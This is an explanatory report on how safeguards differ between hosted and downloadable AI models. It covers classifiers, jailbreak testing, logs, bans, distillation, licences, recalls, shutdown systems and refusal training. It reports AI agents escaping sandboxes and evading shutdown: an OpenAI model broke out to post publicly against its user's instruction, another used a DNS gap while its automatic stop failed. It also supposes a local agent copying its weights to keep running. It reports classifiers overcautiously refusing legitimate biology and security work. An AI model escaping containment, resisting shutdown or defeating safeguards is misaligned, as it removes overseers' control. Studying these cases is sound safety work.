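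| Identity checks, tiered access | Account | Developer can require them | Host can, but users can switch host | None | Maker can use the device account |
| Rate limits | Account or key, server | Developer sets them | Host sets them | Only the hardware's speed | Software can set a cap |
| Input and output classifiers | Control of the software | Developer runs them | Host can run them | Only if the user wants them | Maker can build them in |
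| Review across conversations | Log | Developer can do it | Host can, if it keeps logs | None | Little, unless the device sends data back |
| Account bans | Account | Developer can ban | Host can ban from its own service | None | Maker may be able to disable the feature online |
| Reports to authorities | Someone who sees the content | Developer can report | Host can, if it looks | None | Only what the maker's software detects and sends |
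| Age checks | Account or device settings | Developer can require them | Host can require them | Only parental controls on the device | Maker can use the device account |
| Detection of copying through answers | Logs from many accounts | Developer can do it | Little point, as the weights are public | Little point, as the weights are public | Difficult, as the answers stay on the device |

If a locked device sent users' conversations to its maker, the maker could restore some of the missing safeguards, but many people want on-device AI because it keeps their conversations private.

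### How well do classifiers work?

Anthropic published its first Constitutional Classifiers in January 2025. The "constitution" is a list of rules, in ordinary language, about what the model may and may not help with. Anthropic used the rules to generate artificial examples, then trained the classifiers on them to stop jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. The most dangerous kind is a universal jailbreak, which works for many harmful requests.

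Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives results for that version and its successor from January 2026:

| | First version | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Success rate fell from 86% to 4.4% | One high-risk weakness in 198,000 attempts |
| Universal jailbreaks | One, in a public contest | None in over 1,700 hours of testing |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.38 percentage points more | 0.05% |
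| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |

The two resistance figures measure different things. The first is the share of attacks that succeeded in an automated test, and the second is the number of serious weaknesses that human testers found. The original refusal figure is also rather uncertain. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) based it on 5,000 conversations, so the increase of 0.38 percentage points is about 19 extra refusals. The successor's rate comes from a month of real traffic.

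The first version checked the model's inputs and outputs separately, and attackers found ways to make each look harmless by itself. The successor checks them together, which cut successful attacks by more than half but needed 50% more computing. Anthropic offset that increase with a two-stage design whose first stage uses little computing.

Most people wouldn't notice one refusal per 2,000 harmless requests. But a classifier's false alarm rate depends heavily on how much it is designed to cover. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it deliberately made the boundaries much wider, so that only requests that looked very clearly safe got through. Flagged requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic found that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers ran into it more often. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the older model answered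 roughly 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis' index, and the testing company Vals AI got refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

The host could at least correct this later. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses, asked a range of experts for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology requests then went to the weaker model about 85% less often. People could ask about their lab results again, but Fable 5 still wouldn't answer questions on virology, toxicology or molecular design, which professional biologists need answered.

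In cybersecurity, too, a classifier sees the text of a request and often can't tell whether the person has permission to do what they describe. Anthropic lists log analysis and responding to break-ins among the harmless uses that Fable 5's classifiers should allow. Security staff also routinely test networks by attacking them, but Anthropic intends the classifiers to block this until it has better ways of knowing who is asking. Better identity checks would therefore reduce false refusals as well as misuse, but a local model has no host to carry them out.

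### How long does an expert need to get past the safeguards?

The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak for every hosted system it has tested, so the time an expert needs to find one is a better measure of a safeguard than whether it can fail.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares tests of two models released six months apart. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the best-defended subjects. For the first model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness. For the second, the expert had to invent a new attack, which took more than seven hours. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

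In June 2026 the institute tested the launch version of Fable 5. SC Media reported that the institute got past the safeguards in a few hours for single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws, and in about two days for malicious tasks with several steps. The two days can't be compared directly with the seven hours, because the subject and the tasks differ. Cyber safeguards are arguably harder to build than biological weapons safeguards, because harmful and harmless requests are more alike in cyber work.

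Progress has also been very uneven. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems in the December report, and a model with strong defences on biology could be much easier to misuse for other things. More capable models weren't reliably safer. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on science questions explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. The institute thinks resistance depends mostly on how much effort the company puts into building, testing and deploying defences. That is encouraging for hosted models, because a company can choose to put in more effort. Jailbreaking open-weight models took about as long as jailbreaking the less well-defended hosted systems.

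Getting past a safeguard can also make a model's answers worse. Anthropic found that some jailbreaks lowered a model's score on the GPQA Diamond science questions from 74% to as little as 32%, when guessing would give 25%. Other attacks did less damage, and Anthropic worries that attackers will find methods that preserve more of the model's ability. Still, Qwen3.8 27B scores about 90% on the same questions while running on a gaming card. For some purposes, an attacker may be better off with a weaker local model that works normally than with a stronger hosted one they have to trick at every step.

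### What logs and bans catch

Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* reports 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026. That total is a poor measure of dangerous misuse because it includes every kind of violation, such as using Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it, and because one person can open many accounts.

Companies also ban some innocent people. In the same six months, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11% of those appealed. In the previous half-year, it received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, or about 3%. Either the company made more mistakes in 2026 or it reviewed appeals more generously.

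Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing cases with enough detail to show what the attackers were doing. Researchers compared each case with ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, and concluded that attackers were using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations. In the detailed version of the study, Anthropic argues that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones more in how they coordinate the work than in their technical skill.

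The study can't cover undetected attackers, who may be more skilful. But nobody could do a similar study of local models, because no one has the records. When use moves from hosted to local models, defenders can no longer block some attacks, and they lose much of their information about how attackers work.

People who use a hosted model leave revealing evidence with the host. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used ChatGPT to produce social media content criticising the United States under fabricated identities. The same accounts asked ChatGPT to write code to automate logins and to polish their internal work reports, which revealed how the operators were trying to avoid detection. With a local model, those reports would have stayed on the operators' computers.

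A single host still sees only part of what attackers do. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different AI models at different points in an operation. A ban then cuts off their access to one of those models, and the company that imposes it may never learn how they used the others.

Reports to authorities are most routine in child protection. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material. More than four fifths came from hash matching, in which software computes a short fingerprint of an uploaded file and compares it with fingerprints of known abuse images. Another 2,018 came from a classifier designed to detect abuse images that nobody has catalogued yet. Both methods depend on users uploading the material to Anthropic's servers, so they generate no report when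 someone processes such images on their own machine.

Police seem to have made little use of AI companies' records. Anthropic received only two government requests for the content of conversations in the second half of 2025, covering eight accounts, and provided data in both cases. It also received 20 requests for other account information and provided data in seven. Requests may increase as investigators get used to making them, but so far hosted models have been valuable as a source of evidence mainly through the companies' own investigations.

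### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. A competitor can do the same without permission and gain some of the stronger model's abilities without having its weights.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese AI developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. A host that judged each account by volume alone would probably have missed most of them, but it can also look for related questions coming from many accounts.

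People who copy a model want its reasoning as well as its final answers. Companies often hide this reasoning because it would help a competitor reproduce the model's abilities. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, describes operators who manipulated its models into revealing hidden reasoning without needing to break into OpenAI's systems.

That month, the NSA, CISA and FBI added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list of companies accused. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), says the six companies extracted billions of tokens from American models. They allegedly sent requests through cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of intermediaries, and switched automatically to another route when a host blocked one. Spreading requests this way defeats bans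 on individual accounts and makes it hard for any single provider to see the whole campaign.

Copying matters for local models because these companies make many of the strongest open-weight ones. Answers copied from a hosted model can influence weights that people download months later. Hosts that prevent copying may therefore lengthen the capability lag.

It's hard to know how much distillation helps the Chinese companies. The American agencies call it the core of those companies' development strategy, but they and American developers both have reasons to stress the role of copying. Billions of tokens are few compared with the trillions that large models learn from in the first phase of training, but they would matter much more in the final phase, where a modest number of good examples can change a model's behaviour a lot. So copying probably helps these companies catch up faster, but it's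 unlikely to account for most of what their models can do.

Hosts seem to be getting better at stopping distillation. Fable 5 has a classifier to detect it, and suspected copiers get answers from a weaker model. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had reduced copiers' data collection by around 90 to 99%. For a campaign of 16 million exchanges, that would leave between 160,000 and 1.6 million. The reduction is hard to estimate because copiers who learn to hide better would also seem to collect less.

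If copying helps open-weight models keep up and the defences against it work, models trained from late 2026 on should fall further behind. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when it came out in November, but its developers had probably collected most of their training data before the new defences took effect.

### Usage policies and licences

A usage policy is part of the contract a user accepts when opening an account with an AI company. It might forbid malware development, fraud or harassment. The company rarely needs a court to enforce it, because it can refuse a request or close the account itself. The UK AI Security Institute points out that a developer that keeps its weights private can enforce its policy because it controls every point of access.

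A person who downloads a model usually has no account with the developer, so any rules on use have to come from the licence, which is the developer's permission to use and copy the files. Many leading open-weight models have licences with no such rules. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence in January 2025, and Z.AI chose the same licence for GLM-4.5 later that year. Alibaba's Qwen3 models and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b were released under the Apache 2.0 licence.

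The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences come from ordinary software. The MIT licence lets anyone use, copy, change and sell the work as long as they include the copyright notice. Apache 2.0 adds permission to use the developer's relevant patents and makes the copyright permission irrevocable. Someone who uses a model released under either licence to write malware may be committing a crime but isn't breaking the licence, so the developer has no licence term to enforce. The lack of restrictions is deliberate, because the usual definition of open source forbids licences that rule out particular fields of use.

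In its short usage policy for gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI essentially just asks users to obey the law. Moonshot released Kimi K2 under an MIT licence with an added condition that very large commercial products display the model's name. This condition gives Moonshot credit but has no effect on misuse.

Some developers have tried to restrict use through licence terms. The licence for Meta's Llama 3.1 includes a list of prohibited uses, and if a user breaks the rules, Meta can end the licence and require them to delete the model. Google's terms for Gemma 3 include a similar list, and Google reserves the right to restrict violators' use "remotely or otherwise". The licence for BLOOM, a model that a large group of researchers released in 2022, requires anyone who passes the model on to impose the same use restrictions.

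These terms depend on somebody noticing a violation. Meta can't see what a Llama user types on a laptop, and Google can't remotely disable a Gemma file on an offline computer. Even if a developer learned of a violation, its main remedy would be a lawsuit against someone it might not be able to identify. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects model weights, because a training program sets the numbers rather than a person. If it doesn't, a developer would have to rely on contract law, and someone who got the file from a third party may never have agreed to a contract.

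Restrictive licences probably influence companies, which have lawyers and reputations and can't easily hide what their products do, but they are a poor defence against people prepared to break the criminal law. Developers may also be moving away from such licences. DeepSeek released the first version of its V3 model in December 2024 under a licence that listed forbidden uses, then switched to the MIT licence for the updated version three months later.

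### Do imperfect safeguards give false comfort?

A critic could say that hosted safeguards mostly make people feel safer than they are. Experts get past every one of them, and a determined attacker can switch to a downloaded model, while biologists and security staff put up with refusals every day. If governments believe developers have misuse under control, they may also prepare less for attacks.

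The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 supports part of this criticism. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and demonstrate how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested other models on the same material. Several weaker models found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot's family of open-weight models. All the models tested could reproduce the demonstration, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

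Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, even though attackers could already do the same thing with other models. The classifier also flags more of customers' harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

The UK AI Security Institute accepts that safeguards won't prevent all misuse. It still argues for them, on the grounds that strong defences on the most capable and widely used systems delay the point at which a dangerous ability becomes cheap and common. It calls this delay an "adaptation buffer". Many people who would try a 10-minute attack could not carry out one that takes a specialist two days.

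Some attackers also use hosted models when they could run local ones. Capable open-weight models were freely available throughout the year in which Anthropic collected its 832 cases, but those attackers used Claude. They presumably wanted the best model with the least trouble and underestimated how much the host could see. More attackers could switch to local models as these get better and easier to install, or as they learn from the companies' threat reports how much hosts can see.

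The reply seems convincing where hosted models can do something that downloadable ones can't, and much less so otherwise. Anthropic's draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks accounts for this by measuring what an attacker gains compared with other tools available at the time. One of its examples is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw before anyone else knew about it would have rated as severe. It would rate zero today because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell.

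A classifier on a hosted model loses much of its value once someone publishes the weights of a model that can do what the classifier blocks. The host then has good reason to relax the classifier, because it still refuses some legitimate requests. Logs stay useful for longer because they can still expose attackers who prefer the hosted model.

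## Can a local model be patched, stopped or recalled?

The person running a local model can replace it or switch it off, but its developer cannot. A hosted model runs only on the company's servers, so the company can change or remove it for all users at once.

### How a host fixes a model

OpenAI used two kinds of fix within a few days in April 2025. On 25 April it updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. By Sunday 27 April the problem was obvious. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night, which quickly reduced the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI had to keep the service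 stable.

A new instruction is the fastest fix because the host only has to add text before the user's words, but the model may follow it imperfectly. Going back to an earlier version completely removes a fault that the update introduced, but it also removes any improvements the update made.

Training a new classifier takes longer. In June 2026, Anthropic took at most 18 days to train one against the technique Amazon researchers had used to make Claude Fable 5 find software flaws. That period included CAISI's review of the safeguards, Tom's Hardware reported.

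Changing the weights is the slowest fix. A short round of fine-tuning may take only days, but the developer must then repeat its tests, because training that improves one behavior can make another worse. Sometimes the developer starts training over. When one of OpenAI's research models got around a block on internet access in September 2026, the company decided not to resume training it and planned a new run, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

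| Fix | Time it takes a host | What a local user would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| New instruction | Hours, for GPT-4o | Paste the new text into their own software |
| Earlier version | About a day, for GPT-4o | Keep the old file or find another copy |
| New classifier | Up to 18 days, for Fable 5 | Install a second model and find memory for it |
| Retrained weights | Usually weeks or months | Download a new file and delete the old one |

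A local user can do everything in the last column, and many would if the fault bothered them. Someone annoyed by a model's flattery, for example, has a good reason to install a better version. Voluntary updates can therefore deal with many accidents, but with very little deliberate misuse, because someone who uses the model to write malware has no reason to install a classifier that blocks it.

### The suspension of June 2026

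A host can also withdraw a model completely. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a government order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer that day, which it said affected hundreds of millions of people.

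The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day and was due to return to the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud platforms later. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model was aligned with American interests.

Anthropic obeyed the order but argued it was a mistake. The letter gave no details of the security concern. The government described its evidence only verbally, and that evidence was of a narrow technique, essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic argued that if this were enough to recall a model, no frontier developer could release anything new. The company does think the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law that sets out a fair and transparent process.

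Anthropic had an interest in getting its product back, but its main point is hard to dismiss, because other public models, including Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. The US government could perhaps have ordered American companies to stop hosting Kimi, but no order to Moonshot or anyone else would have disabled the copies people had already downloaded. The suspension therefore removed two models that had monitoring and classifiers, while people could still use one that had neither.

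The power to withdraw a model can still be useful. If Fable 5 had been able to do something dangerous that no downloadable model could do, a single letter would have ended public access to that ability within hours. The effectiveness of a withdrawal, like that of classifiers, depends on the capability lag.

### Stopping agents that misbehave on their own

An agent can do harm while trying to complete a legitimate task, and then the ability to stop it matters to everyone, including the person who started the agent. Much of the discussion about safeguards assumes a malicious user instead.

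OpenAI describes a case from its own research in which an internal model found a way to train a small language model faster. The user told it to post the results only on Slack, the company's internal chat service, but the task's instructions mentioned submitting results to GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the task's instructions instead of the user's. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, the closed environment meant to block outside access, then got out and posted its work publicly. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task because they were less persistent.

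A more serious incident occurred on 20 September 2026, while an OpenAI agent was practising research tasks that involved searching. The agent found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns internet names into addresses, and used it to send a question to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, as TechSpot reported, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

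OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published on 18 November, describes its present arrangements. A central system for research work stops models at most 35 seconds after the decision to intervene, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. An agent that writes 100 tokens per second would produce 3,500 tokens in that time, compared with 900,000 in two and a half hours.

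Two features of the design seem more important than its speed. The system acts on the servers that generate the model's output, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into their program. The models also stop if Control Room breaks down. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) attributes the remaining delay to the way the servers store their permission to run for a short time before checking it again, and reports that OpenAI is trying to eliminate it.

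Control Room covers research inside OpenAI, so the 35-second figure doesn't measure how fast the company could stop a customer's agent. In both cases, though, an agent running on a hosted model needs the host to generate every token. Even if the agent has broken into a computer on another continent, it can't decide what to do next once the host stops generating tokens.

Someone running an agent at home can stop it faster than OpenAI can, by closing the program or unplugging the computer. But they first have to notice that something is wrong, and usually nobody is watching an agent that works overnight. Few individuals will manage anything comparable to OpenAI's monitoring, which covers all output from frontier models in its research systems and has staff ready to respond. Even so, OpenAI needed nearly three hours in September.

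A local agent might also survive being switched off. If it can read its own weights and has access to another machine, it could in principle copy itself there and keep running. Over a 100-megabit-per-second connection, the 17 GB file of Qwen3.8 27B would take about 23 minutes to send, and the 1.56 TB of Kimi K3 would take about a day and a half. A hosted agent would first have to steal its weights from the company's servers. Limiting what a local agent's account can read and where it can send data would prevent most of this copying, but the owner has to set up those limits.

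Some American lawmakers want to require developers to be able to stop their models. CPO Magazine describes a bill under which a developer could face fines of up to $20 million a day for failing to shut down a rogue AI when required. The developer of a hosted model could comply, but the developer of an open-weight model could shut down only its own service, not the copies on other people's machines.

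### How a published model changes, or doesn't

When a developer improves an open-weight model, it normally publishes a new file next to the old one. Copies that people have already downloaded don't change. To update, users have to hear about the new version, download many gigabytes and check that their other software still works with it.

Many people who run local models use a version that somebody else compressed or fine-tuned for a particular job, rather than the developer's file. A correction to the original reaches these versions only if their makers repeat their work on the corrected model, and some will have lost interest long ago. Silicon Sands News, a newsletter for investors, cites a report to the US Congress which found that people had published more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family by March 2026. Casper and colleagues add that such chains of modification often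 cross several countries, which makes it hard to establish who is responsible for a fault, let alone who should fix it.

The software that runs the model also needs updates. In May 2024 the security company Wiz reported a flaw in Ollama, a popular program for running local models, that could let an attacker take over the machine. Ollama released a fix within days, but in June Wiz still found many unpatched copies that anyone could reach over the internet. Ollama now downloads its own updates on Macs and Windows computers, which makes the software easier to keep up to date than the weights. Servers that somebody set up and forgot are the most likely to stay vulnerable.

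Old model files can be dangerous in a similar way. Many use a format called pickle, which can run a program on the user's machine as soon as the file opens. In early 2024 the security company JFrog found over 100 malicious models of this kind on Hugging Face, according to Silicon Sands News. The AI community has since moved to a safer format that only stores data, but nobody can convert the old files on other people's disks.

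There is little good data on how long people keep using old models. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, was still getting millions of downloads a month from Hugging Face in 2025, even though far better models of the same size were available for free. These figures probably overstate its use because they include downloads by automated tests, but they also leave out continued use of copies downloaded earlier. By contrast, when a host retires a model, use of it on that service ends on a known day.

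### Attempts to take a model back

Developers have occasionally tried to withdraw a model after publishing its weights. In April 2024 a research team at Microsoft released WizardLM-2, a family of language models, and deleted it within about a day, saying it had forgotten a required test for toxic output. By then other people had the files, and they put copies back on Hugging Face. Hosting companies offered the largest version, and some kept it available for more than a year. Microsoft had used the Apache 2.0 licence, so it had no obvious legal ground for demanding that they stop.

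In December 2023 researchers at Stanford found child sexual abuse images in a dataset that the developers of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, had drawn on for training. They recommended that sites stop distributing models based on version 1.5 without safety measures. The American company Runway deleted its official copy from Hugging Face in August 2024 without giving a reason, and programs that fetched the model from that address stopped working. Volunteers soon put up a mirror on the same site, and people have since downloaded it millions of times. The model takes up about 4 GB and runs on an ordinary gaming card, so many users already had their own copy and wouldn't have noticed the deletion.

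A company can remove a model from its own website while copies stay available elsewhere. In November 2025, the American senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, had invented an allegation of sexual misconduct against her. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where anyone could try it, and said it had never meant the model for answering consumers' factual questions. Developers could still reach Gemma through Google's paid service, and the weights stayed on Hugging Face. Anyone who had downloaded the model could still ask it the same question and get the same false answer.

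Casper and colleagues note that removing the official copy can make a model much less accessible, even though existing copies remain. A recall probably works best if it comes within hours, before people have made mirrors, and if the model is very large. Few individuals keep a 1.56 TB file in case it disappears, and a small number of hosts could agree to stop offering it. A popular 17 GB model may be on thousands of private disks by the end of its first day, so the models that run on consumer hardware are also the hardest to recall.

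### What can two weeks of delay achieve?

A developer can't take weights back once it has published them, so its last chance to act is before release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave this reason in July 2025 for postponing the company's first open-weight language model since GPT-2. OpenAI ran further safety tests and released gpt-oss-120b about three and a half weeks later.

According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.AI similarly held back the weights of GLM-5.3, a 753-billion-parameter model, for two weeks in August 2026 because the company found it so good at discovering and exploiting software flaws. Z.AI used the time to test and strengthen its safety controls, and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. It also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. Its GLM models had already found more than 2,400, over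 1,000 of which the company rated as high or critical.

The test results suggest that defenders stood to gain a good deal from early access. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives the following scores from Z.AI's tests:

| Model | Finding known flaws (CyberGym) | Exploiting flaws (ExploitBench) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5% | 54.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | 76.5% |
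| Kimi K3 | not given | 32.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | not given | 24.4% |

GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models at finding flaws, a skill defenders need, but was well behind them at turning flaws into working attacks. Its exploitation score had more than doubled since GLM-5.2, even though Z.AI had mainly trained it to find flaws. A developer surprised by a result like this has good reason to pause and examine the model before publishing it.

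However, two weeks is very little time to fix other people's software. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it. The delay also added only roughly a tenth to the head start defenders already had, since the UK AI Security Institute estimated in July that open-weight models lag the frontier in cyber skills by 4 to 7 months. Only the chosen partners could use the extra time, so a small supplier of hospital software probably gained nothing from it.

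The delay is more useful for finding faults in the model itself, while Z.AI could still correct them or cancel the release. How many faults are found depends on who is testing. Anthropic, the US and UK governments and several outside organisations spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its release, but Amazon's researchers still found another way past them soon afterwards. GPT-4o's flattery got through OpenAI's tests and became obvious after two days of public use. Giving the public access on the developer's own servers would therefore probably reveal more faults than giving a few partners access for the same period. Z.AI sold hosted access to GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights. Two weeks of that would have been long enough to catch a fault like GPT-4o's, but not one that takes months to appear, such as users becoming dependent on a model.

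While Z.AI was holding back the full model, it published the weights of a smaller one, GLM-5.3 Flash, with 320 billion parameters. People could already try the smaller model on hosted services under another name, so it had received some public testing. A heavily compressed version fits on a single desktop with 128 GB of memory, while the full model needs about 377 GB at 4 bits. Z.AI's two-week delay therefore applied to the model that few individuals can run at home. The delay makes sense if the full model is much more dangerous, but the smaller one would be harder to recall.

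Some people thought GLM-5.3 needed little caution, while others thought Z.AI had not shown enough. Three days after the announcement, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned that open-weight models with such skills would speed up attacks considerably. OpenAI competes with Z.AI, and its own agents had broken into Hugging Face a few weeks earlier. Earlier tests of another model, Kimi K3, suggested less cause for concern. The American and British institutes tested it in July on 41 exploitation tasks, and it never achieved the most serious result, which was running code of its choice on the target. With their safeguards off, the strongest closed models did so on an average of 20 tasks. GLM-5.3 was clearly better than Kimi K3 at this work, so Kimi K3's result is only partly reassuring.

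Z.AI acknowledged that it would have no control over how people changed or used the model after the two weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register for their most capable cyber models for as long as the companies offer them. A delay gives the developer some of a host's powers for a short time. A longer delay would extend those powers, but a competitor might publish a similar model first.

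### Why people want a model that nobody can change

According to the UK AI Security Institute, one benefit of open-weight models is that they give users a dependable base that providers can't change or withdraw. The cases above help explain why this is a major reason for many users to run a model locally.

GPT-4o's flattery came from an update. Because OpenAI could change the model for everyone, the fault spread to hundreds of millions of people, but the company could also remove it a few days later. Someone running a local copy of the earlier version would never have had the problem. Researchers also need stable models, because they can't repeat an experiment on a model that its host has altered or retired.

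Some people also become attached to a particular model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users protested, and the company brought the old model back for paying customers within days. It removed GPT-4o again in February 2026. Users who still preferred it had no say in the decision and no way to keep the model. OpenAI had reasons to want that power, since critics blamed GPT-4o for encouraging unhealthy dependence in some users.

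When Fable 5 disappeared that Friday evening in June, companies that had built products on it could only wait or switch to another model. Silicon Sands News points out that the Commerce Department kept the power to reimpose the controls, and that a few weeks later Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to China's best models. Neither government could take away a model that a company already had on its own machines.

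Hosts can meet part of this demand. OpenAI and Anthropic let business customers choose a dated version of a model, which stays the same until the host retires it. This protects customers from unwanted updates while the host keeps its classifiers, its logs and the ability to stop the model in an emergency. It can't protect them from an emergency stop that turns out to be unjustified. A company that can't tolerate 18 days without its AI needs a second model that it has already tested on the same work, and only a local one can't be suspended by an outsider.

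## Which safeguards stay in the weights after download?

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the only safeguards that go with every copy are those built in during training. The developer can teach the model to refuse some requests, keep dangerous material out of the training data, or try to make the model hard to retrain. These safeguards all work offline, and they differ mainly in how hard they are to undo.

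### Refusal training

Models learn to refuse near the end of their training. The developer collects harmful requests, trains the model to answer them with refusals, and rewards it for refusing new ones. The model keeps all its earlier knowledge but acquires a strong habit of not sharing some of it. Anyone who has the weights can remove that habit at low cost. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost for GLM-5.3 at about $1,200.

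Most people who want a model without refusals don't have to modify one themselves, because others have shared models they have already modified. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had explicitly fine-tuned to lack safeguards. Many must be variants of the same few originals, so users have fewer distinct options than the count suggests, but they need only one good model.

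Some developers also train their models to refuse much less than others do. In 2026 the nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks and on tasks in biology that could serve either medicine or weapons. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it.

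CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports more mixed results. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers, without Z.AI's hosted protections. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 cyber requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten longer tasks that required it to build an attack on a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

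The two evaluations are consistent if GLM-5.2 mostly bases its refusals on how a request sounds. Such refusals stop people who announce a harmful purpose, which few competent attackers would do. The UK AI Security Institute also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open-weight models, although DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused.

Part of Claude's lead in these comparisons comes from its host. CAISI tested the American models with their hosted classifiers on, because that is how the public gets them. The weights of Opus 4.7 alone would probably refuse less often, so the models' refusal training likely differs less than their refusal rates do. Hosted models also vary in how well they resist jailbreaks. The Next Web reports that testers at Far.ai, a nonprofit, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

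Z.AI did more for GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen list systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks, but only the training is in the weights. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic ran this test on a competitor's product, and Claude again had the advantage of its hosted protections.

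The result matters more because GLM-5.3 is a capable model. According to Vonk, it built complete browser exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on one test. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to vetted defenders five months earlier, succeeded in 56.

Users can also weaken a model's refusal training by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes research in which well-meaning users weakened safety training while fine-tuning a model for another purpose, and standard evaluations often failed to detect the change. A firm that fine-tunes a model on its own customer emails could unknowingly end up with a less cautious chatbot than the one it downloaded.

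### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

An attacker gains little by removing a model's refusals if the model never learned the dangerous facts. A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, when it processes trillions of tokens of text. Filtering removes selected documents from that text before pretraining begins.

The best-known test is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, some on filtered text and others on unfiltered text. To filter the text, a fast program first checked every document for terms common in writing about biological threats. Documents without any went straight into the training data, and a classifier judged the rest. According to Casper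 and colleagues, filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, but it also removed many harmless documents.

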